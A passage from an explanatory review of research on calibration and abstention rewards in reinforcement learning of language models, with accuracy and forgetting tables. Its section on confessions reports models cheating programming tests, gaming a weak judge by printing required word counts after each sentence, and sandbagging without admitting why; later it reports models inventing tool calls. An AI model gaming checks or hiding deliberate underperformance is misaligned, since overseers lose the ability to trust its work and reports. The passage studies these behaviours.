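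The main experiments trained models without a KL penalty on either HotpotQA or mathematics. The control used an ordinary correctness reward. The table gives percentage accuracy on the training task and average accuracy across five or six other datasets. These other datasets ranged from trivia to graduate-level science and, for the models trained on HotpotQA, included two mathematics tests.

| Starting model and training data | Test | Before | Correctness reward | With calibration |
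|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Same task | 39.7 | 63.0 | 62.1 |
| | Other tasks | 53.3 | 53.9 | 56.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Same task | 56.1 | 72.9 | 72.7 |
| | Other tasks | 47.8 | 52.5 | 50.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B, HotpotQA | Same task | 16.4 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| | Other tasks | 47.8 | 50.8 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | Same task | 61.1 | 62.7 | 61.8 |
| | Other tasks | 62.8 | 65.5 | 65.6 |

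The calibration term lowered accuracy on the training task by less than a point each time. On other tasks, the four differences from the control averaged close to zero. With the term, the first model's gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 37 points to 3 on HotpotQA, and from 46 to 21 on the other tasks. No model in the table did worse on other tasks than before training.

Damani and colleagues gave one variant brief supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning on mathematics, using 500 examples with analyses written by DeepSeek R1. Its accuracy on other tasks ended up at 43.8%, which looked like forgetting. When they read the responses, they found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a sentence to the prompt that warned against this raised accuracy to 49.8%, so most of the apparent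 loss came from a formatting habit.

They also trained a model with an abstention reward of 0.5, which gives the same 50% threshold as TruthRL, and then told it at test time never to abstain. It scored 62.1% on HotpotQA and 54.0% on other tasks, almost the same as the control's 63.0% and 53.9%. This test is similar to the forced-answer test described earlier. The result suggests that an abstention reward can teach a model when to abstain without making its answers less accurate, though the evidence comes from one model and the tests did not include coding.

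### Confessions

In another experiment, Damani and colleagues rewarded only calibration. When the reward applied to the whole response, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to zero. When the reward applied only to the analysis and the stated confidence, not to the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

OpenAI's work on confessions, introduced in 2025, similarly separates the reward for honesty from the reward for the task. The model first does its task and receives the usual reward. It then gets a further message requesting a confession, in which it lists what a good answer should have achieved, judges whether its answer did so, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the confession for honesty alone. A model that cheated on a programming test can therefore admit it, earn the confession reward and keep the reward for the test.

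Separating the two rewards could protect task performance because admitting a failure does not lower the task reward. If one reward covered both the answer and the confession, a model might attempt less to avoid penalties. Separation removes that incentive, provided that the confession reward does not also train the answer. But both rewards still change the same weights, so their gradients can interfere in the ways described earlier.

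Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that honesty is easier to reward than good work. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of fooling the tests, cheating earns more reward on average. Even if a false confession also fools its judge half the time, an honest confession earns more on average as long as the judge accepts true confessions more than half the time. That should be easy to achieve, because the model can point to how it cheated.

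One experiment used the same weak judge to grade both the answers and the confessions. The task was to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, and the judge counted badly. The model learned to print the required number after each sentence, whether or not the sentence had that many words. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failed answers, while the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%.

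In later tests on other kinds of misbehaviour, training made the model more likely to admit that the behaviour had caused it to fail an objective. An exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly, where the model often admitted giving wrong answers but not why. Barak and colleagues give no scores for the main tasks before and after training, so the argument that general capabilities are protected remains untested.

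Confessions also help users less than abstention does. A model asked about Willenborg could still answer "New York" and admit only afterwards that it was guessing, and the admission helps the user only if someone reads it.

### Training on current responses

The reward only partly explains why TruthRL left mathematics intact. Another reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on responses it has just written, known as on-policy data. Chen, Razin and colleagues, whose comparison of GRPO with and without a KL penalty is in the previous section, also compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning. They trained each model on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle about reaching a target number. The supervised targets were correct responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the average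 loss on the others, in points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model | Trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
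| | Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The losses elsewhere include two tests of safety behaviour as well as mathematics, so not all of them are losses of capability. But the pattern also held in ordinary conversation. Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to 11.6% after supervised training on MMLU, but only to 41.2% after GRPO. A lower learning rate reduced the damage from supervised training, but the model then learned less. REINFORCE, a simpler method that does not compare responses within a group, caused almost as little forgetting as GRPO. Chen, Razin and colleagues therefore attribute the reduced forgetting to the on-policy data rather than the details of the algorithm.

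They illustrate the idea with a simulated distribution that has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised training pulls probability towards the new target from everywhere, including the old peak. Training on the model's own samples mostly moves the new-task peak, which is closer to the target, and leaves the old peak in place. This advantage shrank in the simulation when the target was far from anything the model already did. A model that almost never abstains may be in that position, which would be a reason to start from one that sometimes does.

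Chen, Razin and colleagues found that training on the starting model's own responses was not enough to prevent forgetting. They sampled responses from it once, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two passes. Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 14.0 points on other tasks when trained this way on MMLU, compared with 0.5 with GRPO. When they generated new responses at the start of each pass, forgetting was mild or absent, and the models matched or beat ordinary supervised training on the target task. This takes much less compute than generating responses at every step.

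They tested no abstention task, but the method would suit one, because regenerating the responses would also refresh outdated labels. A comparison by Wei, Yang and colleagues partly supports this, since fresh data helped, though not reliably. They trained a model with DPO and rebuilt the preference pairs after each round. The average difference between right and wrong answers rose from −10.1 points to 12.6 after three further rounds, then fell to −2.0 after a fourth. TruthRL, which generates new responses throughout training, reached 25.6.

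### What reasoning training does to abstention

On-policy training can preserve unrelated skills and still make a model worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues built AbstentionBench to measure how well models abstain. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing details, outdated facts or no known answer. A language model judges whether each response is an abstention, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

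The two reasoning models that abstained 24% less than their predecessors were DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1, both from early 2025. They also abstained less on mathematics and science questions, even though s1.1 had become more accurate in those subjects. Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens made it more accurate still, but it abstained about as often as before on one set of unanswerable mathematics problems and less often on another.

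Both models learned by supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by another model, so their decline is weak evidence about on-policy training. The final stage of Tülu 3 is a better test because it used reinforcement learning, and abstention fell there too. This is compatible with the findings of Chen, Razin and colleagues, who measured skills that the reward did not target, whereas a reward with $c=0$ directly favours guessing over abstaining.

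Some of the lost abstention is probably easy to recover. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, and a prompt describing when to abstain made them abstain more often. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

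The effect can also reach tasks absent from training. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) describes experiments by Yin and colleagues on requests for which the model has no suitable tool and should say so. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K alone made models more likely to invent a tool call, although the training data contained no tools. Instructions in the prompt helped only marginally. DPO reduced the invented calls but also made the model less useful. In the 2026 study of questions with missing premises, described earlier, reinforcement learning included such questions, and performance on hard mathematics rose slightly. The two studies used different models and tests, so the comparison is loose, but it favours rewarding abstention during reasoning training over trying to restore it afterwards.
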